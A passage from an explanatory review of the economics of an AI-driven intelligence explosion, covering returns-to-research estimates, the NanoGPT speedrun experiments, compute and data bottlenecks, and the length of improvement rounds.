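d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* sets the overall speed. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers who work at the same time repeating one another's work or getting in one another's way. At *λ* = 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.74 times as fast. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At *β* = 0.6, each doubling of *A* cuts the percentage growth that the same researchers can produce by about a third.

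If the number of researchers stays constant, the growth rate falls towards zero for any *β* above 0. Jones could still explain the exponential growth of technology, because he thought technology had let the population, and with it the number of researchers, grow exponentially.

### Replacing human researchers with AI

Suppose that AI does all the research, and let *A* now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour it supplies per unit of compute. An amount of compute *C* then supplies labour of *L* = *CA*, so doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives

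d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

If *C* stays fixed, this is again the equation with growth exponent *p*, where *p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^*λ*, because more AI researchers are at work, and divides it by 2^*β*, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Growth therefore runs away when *λ* is greater than *β*, which means that the returns to research, *r* = *λ*/*β*, exceed 1. Ord instead uses *r* for the exponent *p*, which also has its threshold at 1 but generally differs from *λ*/*β* elsewhere.

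For example, *λ* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.6 give *p* = 1.2 and *r* = 1.33. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before. Swapping the values of *λ* and *β* gives *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.75, and each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last.

Whether growth speeds up depends on *r*, but how sharply it does also depends on *β*, because *p* = 1 + *β*(*r* − 1). If *β* were 0.15 and *r* were still 1.33, *p* would be only 1.05.

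Progress can be fast even if *r* is below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example in which AI takes over all the research, and the first doubling of software capacity takes a month. The one-month figure is a guess based on the very large number of AI researchers that existing chips could run, and the example ignores duplicated effort. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in slightly less than a year. Eth and Davidson guess that this is similar to the yearly progress of the best AI systems today, including gains from better chips and higher spending. At *r* = 3, each doubling takes 37 per cent less time than the last, and software capacity in the model becomes infinite in less than three months.

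*r* is useful because it can be estimated while people are still doing the research. If research effort and software efficiency both grow at steady percentage rates, the equation implies that *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every year and research effort doubles every two years, *r* is 2.

### The estimates so far

Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI made early estimates of this kind in 2024. For computer chess they found an *r* of about 0.83, so each doubling of research effort produced slightly less than one doubling of efficiency. Eth and Davidson also report Epoch estimates of 1.1 for programs that solve linear optimization problems, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For image recognition, Epoch measured effort by the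 number of researchers in the field and got 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4.

Later estimates mostly reuse the same few fields. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated research effort from the number of published papers and covered both language models and image recognition. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compiled the earlier estimates and added one based mainly on the falling cost of running AI.

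| Estimate | Field or method | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and co-authors, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several fields, adjusted by judgement | None given | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed hardware |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Image recognition, paper counts | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
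| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models, paper counts | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are slightly above 1, but only the language-model estimate based on paper counts has a statistical range entirely above 1. The image-recognition estimates share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

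Eth and Davidson's wide range depends heavily on two adjustments. They thought *r* might be up to twice as high as the data on training efficiency suggest, because developers also improve models after training and make them run faster. They allowed for perhaps another doubling because software research also gives AI new abilities. Both adjustments are plausible, but nobody has measured them. Eth and Davidson lowered their range to 0.5–2 for a future with fixed hardware, partly because past researchers kept getting more compute for their experiments.

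All these numbers describe past research. Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall eventually, reaching zero when the software is as good as the hardware allows. They argue that the sooner AI takes over the research, the more likely *r* is to still be above 1 at that point.

### What to count as research

Dividing one growth rate by another is easy. The difficulty is in deciding what should go into each of them.

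Counting only papers on language models leaves out useful work from other fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network. These connections came largely from image recognition and are now common in language models. But counting every paper on image recognition would include a lot of work that never helped language models.

Ho and Whitfill therefore also estimated *r* from the staff and compute of one company, OpenAI, from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a continuous rate of about 0.85 a year (a factor of 2.3 each year), and spending on compute grew at about 1.3 (a factor of 3.7). They put the growth of software efficiency at about 1.1. If only staff count as research effort, *r* is 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. If compute also counts, with a weight of two-thirds to match its share of research spending, *r* is about 0.96. In these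 estimates, whether *r* is above the threshold of 1 depends on whether compute counts as research effort.

Measuring growth in research staff across the whole field, instead of at one company, changes the estimate of *r* even more. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the AI sector grew by only about 23 per cent a year. Dividing the same software progress by that rate would make *r* about 5. OpenAI benefited from some of this outside work, but nobody knows how much.

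Staff and compute also rose together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If a company doubles its researchers and its chips in the same year and its software gets twice as good, it is unclear whether the researchers produced the whole gain or would have found little without the extra experiments. The difference matters a great deal for a software-only explosion, in which the chips stay the same. Ho and Whitfill calculated that if compute contributes two-thirds of research output, the effective returns are only a third as large, which puts all their estimates below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace compute, and the result depended on which compute they counted.

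Software progress is no easier to measure. Tadepalli combined four estimates of it, and each would give a very different *r* if used alone with the same growth in research staff:

| What the estimate measures | Yearly improvement | *r* if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, after allowing for better hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train language models to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
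| Compute needed to train image recognition to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that help equally at any scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The compute needed to run a model matters most for *r*, because it determines how many AI researchers a given set of chips can support. But the estimate based on it uses only about a year and a half of data from a small number of open models, so Tadepalli gave it half the weight and split the rest equally among the other three.

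The estimate in the last row is so low because of how it treats scale. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older network designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a roughly 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of that came from innovations that save more compute as training runs get larger, and only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. If this is right, much of what looks like software progress depended on ever larger training runs, and past growth rates are a poor guide to what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed amount of compute. Leaving this estimate out and keeping the relative weights of the others would raise Tadepalli's *r* from 1.07 to about 1.26.

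Ho and Whitfill think that more statistical analysis of existing data would add little. They suggest experiments such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. Such experiments would separate the effects of compute and labour, which company records can't do, but they would be extremely expensive at the scale of the largest models.

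### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Substituting *CA* for *L* assumes that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly doubt that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would achieve much.

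Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Capability is the share *α* of research tasks that it can do at all. An AI that gets better at a task it could already do therefore counts as more efficient rather than more capable, which differs from everyday usage. Cunningham and co-authors draw a similar distinction in their 2026 calibration.

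If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that people still have to do eventually hold everything back. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed

1/(1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

times what the people could produce alone. Here *σ* measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61, for which the limit is about 6 times the human output if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90 per cent. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, those limits would be 2 and 10.

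If AI only becomes more capable, it can do more of the research tasks, but the same compute has to cover all of them. The total supply of research labour therefore stays fixed, so progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

Runaway growth in this model requires both of these conditions:

*r*_E = *λη*/*β* > 1 and *r*_C = *λμ*/((1 − *σ*)*β*) > 1

*A* is now a general level of AI technology. A 1 per cent rise in *A* makes AI *η* per cent more efficient and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by *μ* per cent. Each doubling of cumulative research has to more than double both the efficiency of AI and the limit that the human tasks impose. If *η* is 1, the efficiency condition is *λ*/*β* > 1.

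The figure of 1.07 in the table of estimates is *r*_E. To estimate *r*_C, Tadepalli used tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Since 2023 this horizon had doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributed 46 per cent of its growth to software. If tasks become rarer with length as they do in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. These figures give an *r*_C of 3.45, with a 95 per cent range of 0.60 to 8.22.

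The evidence for that margin is thin. The estimate of how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest about 18 hours. Fitting it to all tasks of more than one hour would lower *r*_C to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, while much of research consists of deciding what to try without either.

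In simulations that varied all the inputs, both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only reflect how much the published evidence varies. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would prevent the explosions it produces.

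It also can't describe an AI that chooses research directions better than any person, except by treating the AI as more efficient at that task. Ord objects more broadly to models in which *A* measures efficiency. He thinks they describe a "labour explosion", since the amount of work that AI can do grows while each unit of that work stays as clever as before. He suggests that these models give something like a lower bound, because an AI could always put some of its effort into becoming more intelligent if that worked better.

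This is a good argument once AI can do every part of the research. Before then, as Tadepalli's model shows, adding more of the same kind of labour can leave some tasks undone, so a model that counts only labour may predict too much growth. Modelling intelligence directly wouldn't settle this either, because nobody knows how much research a more intelligent AI would do. Ho and Whitfill point out that doubling researchers' intelligence might be worth far more than doubling their number, which would raise *r*. But intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than efficiency in response to the same research, which would lower *r*.

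### Two years of the NanoGPT speedrun

Research effort is easier to track on a single problem than across a whole field. METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two, a 33-fold speed-up. All of the speed-up came from software, because the chips stayed the same.

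METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records to estimate the work involved. They recalled spending about 142 hours, mostly on ideas that failed, to achieve improvements that added up to 9.8 per cent. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and related discussions, then scaled up those estimates to match the interviews. The result was about 16 hours of human work for each 1 per cent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

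The first 18 records had been far cheaper, at about $200 per 1 per cent, mostly because contributors were importing techniques that others had already worked out. From January 2025 the cost stayed flat, even as the speed slightly more than doubled. In Jones's equation, a constant cost for each percentage gain means that *β* is about 0, so ideas were not getting harder to find. The same kind of calculation, using figures from Bloom and co-authors, gave a *β* of about 0.19 for chips.

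If *β* were 0 for AI software in general, any positive *λ* would be enough for runaway growth. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range, and the evidence for it is weak. The AI's estimates of the work involved only loosely matched the contributors' own. For one record, it estimated about 7 hours when the contributor remembered 40. If the work needed for a 1 per cent gain had risen by half while the speed doubled, *β* would be 0.58, and such a rise could easily go unnoticed with estimates this rough. The contributors also said that good ideas were becoming scarcer but that their own tools and intuitions were improving. The work needed may therefore have stayed flat only because these two trends happened to cancel out.

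The speedrun also shows how much *r* depends on which past work counts. METR estimates that contributors had done about a fifth of the total work by record 19. Cumulative effort then rose fivefold, or about 2.3 doublings, while speed rose by about 1.2 doublings, which gives an *r* of about 0.5. But the contributors were building on years of published research. If 10,000 useful hours of that research were included, cumulative effort would have risen by only about 13 per cent after record 19, and *r* would be about 7.

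METR then tested whether AI models could continue the work by themselves. Six models started from record 78, set in March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 each. METR measured each model's expenditure horizon, the budget beyond which people would get more improvement for the same money. The gains reported by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The other four models had horizons of about $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5 per cent faster, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 1 per cent. At the rate METR estimated for human work, $10,000 would have made training about 4 per cent faster.

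The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because METR left computing costs out of the human figure, while experiments, many of them probably wasteful, made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR thought a better setup would make the runs cheaper but probably wouldn't increase the largest speed-up the models reached. The horizons also depend on the cost of human work, which is uncertain. If people needed $10,000 for each 1 per cent, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400, and if they needed $1,000, it would be $120.

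The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up was good enough to accept, and about half of GPT-5.5's. He called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs", though he liked a faster data loader that GPT-5.5 designed after finding a delay in its training logs. Some rejected changes, such as freezing part of the network just before the model reached the contest's target, worked only because they were tuned to that exact target.

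These results give some reason to doubt that more AI copies mean proportionally more research. METR suggests that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, so it does well on a small budget and then runs out of improvements it can find. A second copy wouldn't help much, because it would look for the same ones. If this is right, AI labour has steeper diminishing returns than human labour until the models become more capable. That would support Tadepalli's reason for treating capability separately.

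More capable models may already get further. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which came out after the models in the study. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a related contest to improve the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a network's numbers during training. Fable 5's best run closed 81.7 per cent of the gap the company used to measure progress, compared with 39.4 per cent for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's run took 8.7 days and Opus 4.8's took 3, but Fable 5 was already ahead after 24 hours. The scores can't be converted into expenditure horizons because METR studied a different contest, but they suggest that newer models can find improvements that Opus 4.8 missed.

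## Compute, data and human judgement as limiting inputs

Jones's equation has researchers as its only input, so it can't show what happens if AI multiplies the research labour while something else stays scarce. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, is the simplest description of this problem. If a fraction *f* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes

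1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. Making 90 per cent of the work instant therefore speeds up the whole at most tenfold, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. Making 99 per cent instant speeds it up at most a hundredfold.

AlphaEvolve made a routine used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, but this cut Gemini's training time by only 1 per cent. That implies the routine had taken about 5 per cent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 per cent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same reasoning to a model's algorithms. If two necessary processes each use half the compute and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. They expect AI to be better at improving some parts of training than others, and so to produce growth spurts that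 end when the less improved parts take up most of the compute.

Researchers can often reorganise their work to need less of the slow part, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that this is impossible. For example, a team short of chips can think more carefully about which experiments to run, while one short of people can run more experiments and spend less time choosing them.

### When thought can replace experiments

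Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. If *K* is the compute available for experiments and *L* is research labour, the effective research effort is

*F* = (*γK*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

Here *γ* is the weight on compute, and *σ* measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. At *σ* = 1 the formula becomes *K*^*γ* *L*^(1 − *γ*). The table shows what extra labour achieves with fixed compute, equal weights on the two inputs and a starting research effort of 1.

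| *σ* | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

When *σ* is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of chips. When *σ* is below 1, they are complements. Extra researchers still help at first, but they all need the same chips, so research effort approaches a ceiling that only more compute can raise.

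Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through the case in the third row, where *ρ* is −0.2. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. Growth could not keep accelerating, but a year of progress at today's pace would still take less than two weeks. The ceiling also depends heavily on the weights, and with the same *ρ* it falls to 7.6 if compute has a weight of two-thirds.

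Whitfill and Wu worked out how the condition for runaway growth depends on *σ* when compute is fixed. If *σ* is above 1, growth runs away when *λ* is greater than *β*, as in the simpler model without compute. If *σ* equals 1, the condition is stricter, (1 − *γ*)*λ* > *β*. If *σ* is below 1, growth runs away only if *β* is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. With a negative *β*, growth would run away even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

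### What AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate *σ* from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period. The more a company increases its compute per employee in response to such a change, the higher its *σ*. They took staff numbers from a commercial database, wages from company accounts and job listings, and compute prices from chip rental prices. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

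Using the raw amount of compute, they estimated *σ* at 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if *σ* is zero, extra labour alone achieves nothing.

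The estimates disagree because the compute needed for the largest models grew faster than the price of compute fell. Suppose chips become ten times cheaper for the same amount of work, while the largest model needs a thousand times as much compute. A single calculation then costs a tenth as much as before, but a full-size experiment costs a hundred times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute during this period. If research needs raw compute, they were buying more of an input that had become cheaper, as we would expect if it can replace more expensive inputs. If research needs full-size experiments, they were spending more on an input that had become more expensive, as we would expect if nothing else can replace it.

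Neither estimate is firm. The raw-compute figure fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. The full-size-experiment figure stayed far below 1 in every check, but it depends on the strong assumption that research compute was a third of training compute for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu assumed this because they had no yearly data on research compute. The assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments a company can run, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

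Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs 10 per cent. If the one-third figure was wrong by the same factor every year, neither value of *σ* would change, because the error would shift every observation equally. But public data don't show whether the ratio stayed the same.

How much compute limits AI research depends heavily on how well small experiments predict large ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is just as informative as a full-size one, a company can run a thousand small experiments with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu include this factor but assume that it stays constant. If AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small experiments, the factor would rise and compute would limit progress less.

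Ho and Whitfill proposed randomly assigning compute budgets, and also testing new algorithms in training runs of several sizes to see how often gains in small runs also appear in large ones. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still wanted data from a randomised trial of labour and compute. As cheaper alternatives, they suggested running the trial with AI agents instead of people, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

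*RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment suited to the version with AI agents. An experimenter can change an agent's total budget while keeping the rest of the set-up fixed. The agent decides how much of the budget to use for generating data, training models and evaluating them. Such a trial could measure how much a shortage of compute slows an agent down, but a small trial would not settle whether research on the largest models needs full-size experiments.

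### Gains that appear only at larger scale

The history of language models gives some evidence on whether small experiments are enough. An earlier statistical study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of this gain and found that most innovations individually made less than a twofold difference in small models.

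The exception was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The advantage of a modern transformer grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to the compute of a typical notable AI model in 2023, well below that of the largest models. At that scale, the change to transformers accounted for a 352-fold gain, and a better balance between model size and training data for another 3.7-fold. Multiplied by the 2.6-fold gain that doesn't depend on scale, these give a total of about 3,360-fold, which replaces the figure of 6,930 in an earlier version of the paper.

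This extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters. It is also sensitive to how steeply LSTMs improve with scale, and researchers have spent much less effort on tuning large LSTMs than large transformers. But if it is roughly right, the measured rate of progress depends on which older design is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of modern models trained with more compute each year. The models' efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't rise when compared with ordinary transformers.

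That kind of progress would end if training runs stopped growing, and only new inventions could replace it. These might be harder to recognise, because a change that matters greatly in a large run may look unimpressive in a small one. Similarly, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team, reviewed past advances and found that the largest had needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

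Cunningham and colleagues show how strongly compute could limit the gains from better algorithms with a deliberately extreme formula, *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability until *A* equals *T*, after which only more compute does. If *T* stays at 100, *C* can't exceed 10,000 however good the algorithms become.

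They also offer a more hopeful explanation of the history. Companies expected their training runs to keep growing, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale. Researchers with a fixed number of chips would look for different ones. The NanoGPT speedrun offers some support for this, since its 33-fold speed-up needed no extra chips. But the contest measured time rather than the number of calculations, and many of the early gains came from borrowed techniques. It is unclear how long an AI could keep finding such gains once it had used up the borrowed techniques.

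### The supply of data

Training data can also run short. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested how much software progress comes from better data, a question Ho and Whitfill had raised. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one published collection of text, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text made training 12 times more efficient, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe made it only 3.7 times more efficient.

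Most of the collections came from the same web crawl, with better filtering in later years. Filtering a fixed stock of text can bring only limited gains, so progress from this source should eventually slow. The result may not apply to the largest models, which lose less when they learn from poorer text. Patel and Han also scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, and a programming test might have favoured different data.

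AI could loosen this limit in several ways. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could improve the filters by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI could help design the practice environments that developers use after the main training. AI can also write new text to train on, but Patel and Han didn't test how much this adds to the supply of text.

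None of these methods gives access to facts that nobody has recorded. An AI can generate any number of arithmetic problems and check the answers itself, but it can't find out how patients respond to a new drug unless someone gives them the drug. This limit matters less for AI research than for medicine, because most AI experiments happen inside a computer. An AI could therefore become much better at improving algorithms while a lack of data slowed its progress in other fields.

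### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

A good researcher gets more out of the same chips by picking informative experiments, abandoning hopeless ones early and drawing the right conclusions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill in AI models. On eight research tasks, the model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard.

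Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, with a compute multiplier of 2.3, meaning it typically matched the experts' score with less than half the compute. The 95 per cent range was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' had improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

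This supports the reply that smarter researchers need fewer or smaller experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn note that doubling the multiplier has the same effect as doubling the compute available for experiments. In the production function, the ceiling on research effort would then rise with the AI's skill, even if labour and compute were strong complements. But the tasks gave quick, clear feedback, and 40 hours on one chip is far less compute than an experiment on a frontier model uses. Nobody has shown that the same skill would save as much compute in frontier experiments.

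Eth and Davidson of Forethought point out that better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need. This helps less if research needs full-size experiments, because a company that uses its more efficient algorithms to build the most capable model it can will still need the same share of its chips for each full-size test.

TasteVal assigned the models their problems, so it didn't test whether they could choose what to study. That is harder to measure, because a choice of direction may take years to show results and has no automatic score. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which its model Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Anthropic was assessing its own model, and deciding the next step of a project is easier than deciding which project to start.

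If people still had to choose the problems and check the results, and this was a tenth of the work, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to tenfold. But the limit rises as AI takes over more of the work, reaching twentyfold when the human share falls to 5 per cent. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, finds that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. In Tadepalli's model, too, runaway growth requires that the share of tasks only people can do keep shrinking fast enough.

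The tasks that AI cannot yet do may be the hardest for it to learn. A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's article suggested studying what prevents AI from doing each one. One possible reason was a lack of recorded examples of people doing the work. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems with known answers, but there are far fewer examples of someone choosing a research programme and learning years later whether the choice was right.

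### Paying for more chips

Calculations that hold compute fixed leave out the money that better AI can earn. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable still. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in capability increases the money available for training compute by *a* per cent, and 1 per cent more training compute raises capability by *b* per cent. In their model, the loop accelerates if *ab* is greater than 1, even without better algorithms. If *ab* is less than 1, the loop still adds to the effect of better algorithms, so the two together may produce acceleration when neither would alone.

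Nobody has a good estimate of *a*. AI companies pay for their chips largely with investors' money, so their spending depends on what investors expect AI to earn as well as on what it earns now. This lets them buy chips before the extra output exists, but the buying could stop if investors lowered their expectations.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing capacity of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If raw compute limits research, that limit would rise at the same rate. If the limit is the number of full-size experiments, more chips raise it only if companies use them to run more experiments instead of making their largest models bigger.

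Extra chips may also matter more once AI does the research, because they would run both the experiments and the researchers. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* guessed that cutting compute to a fifth would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2 with human researchers and 3.5 with fully automated ones. By the same reasoning, a fivefold increase would speed up automated research more than human research.

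A more capable AI can improve experiments and data filters by changing software, but it can't add chips that way. It could earn money to buy more chips, design better ones or find ways to use less electricity. Someone would still have to build the factories, power stations and data centres, and other people can block their construction. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to at least 20 US data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

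## How long each round of improvement takes

Every route by which AI improves AI involves some wait between one improvement and the moment it helps to produce the next. Ord calls this wait the generation time, a term he borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. A company with enough money can order a new chip factory, for example, but building it takes years.

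Smooth equations such as d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p* have no generation time, because they assume that every gain speeds up research the instant it appears. For example, if d*A*/d*t* = *A*², with *A* starting at 1 and time counted in rounds of six months, *A* becomes infinite at the end of the first round. If research instead adds *A*² in each round, but the gain takes effect only when the round ends, *A* is only 2 after the first round, then 6, 42 and 1,806. It passes 3 million after two and a half years but never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

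### Rounds that shrink towards nothing

If every round takes six months and doubles an AI's ability, growth is exponential. Ability rises fourfold each year and about a thousandfold in five years. Larger gains per round make growth faster, but ability can't become infinite in a finite time while the rounds stay the same length.

Suppose instead that each round takes half as long as the last: 6 months, then 3, then 1.5 and so on. Infinitely many rounds fit into 12 months, so even if each one adds only ten points to some score, the score passes every finite level before the year ends. Most of the rise comes very late. The tenth round takes nearly nine hours and the twentieth takes 30 seconds. When the twentieth ends, 30 seconds of the year remain and the score has risen by only 200 points.

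Ord proved that a model built from such rounds becomes infinite at a definite date exactly when the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If the *n*th round takes 6/*n* months, the rounds keep getting shorter (6, 3, 2, 1.5 months), but their total length has no limit, so no gain per round, however large, would produce a vertical asymptote. If the rounds instead start at 6 months and halve each time, and the gains also halve, from 10 points to 5 to 2.5, the score levels off at 20 after a year.

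In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky described a case in which each round takes half as long as the last. He imagined chip engineers running as software on the chips they design. Computing speed doubles after 18 months, the engineers then think twice as fast, and the next doubling takes nine months. If this pattern continued, the speed would become infinite after three years. Yudkowsky didn't believe this would actually happen, and his example assumed that robotic hands and sensors would speed up along with the engineers.

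That assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the first round takes 18 months, half spent on thinking and half on factory work that can't be sped up. If the thinking time halves each round, the first three rounds take 18, 13.5 and 11.25 months, and later rounds approach nine. Growth settles into an exponential, with a doubling about every nine months, even though the thinking soon takes almost no time. Ord considers a floor like this very likely, because each route to better AI seems to need some minimum amount of time.

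### What fills a round today

The length of a round depends on which part of AI development is improving. These rough times come from Ord and from Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose rounds take about four hours, is an example for the first row.

| What changes | Time for one round | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| The harness around a model | Seconds to hours | Testing each change |
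| Fine-tuning and other late training | Days to months | Preparing data and training |
| A new model trained from scratch | Months | Experiments and the main training run |
| Chip technology | Many months | Refitting factories and making the new chips |
| The number of chip factories | Years | Construction |
| The basic method of making chips | Decades | Inventing and building new machinery |

For models trained from scratch, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025) estimated that training takes about three months and that the gap between frontier models is one to two years. The gap may have changed since then. Release dates are a rough guide to this gap, since a company can release several models built on the same base.

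Most of the work in a round seems to come before the final training run, which took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the share was also low at two Chinese companies, about 12 per cent of spending at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax. The rest included experiments at several scales, generating data and training unreleased models. Many experiments can run at once, so spending doesn't translate directly into time, but a good AI researcher could save the most in these steps.

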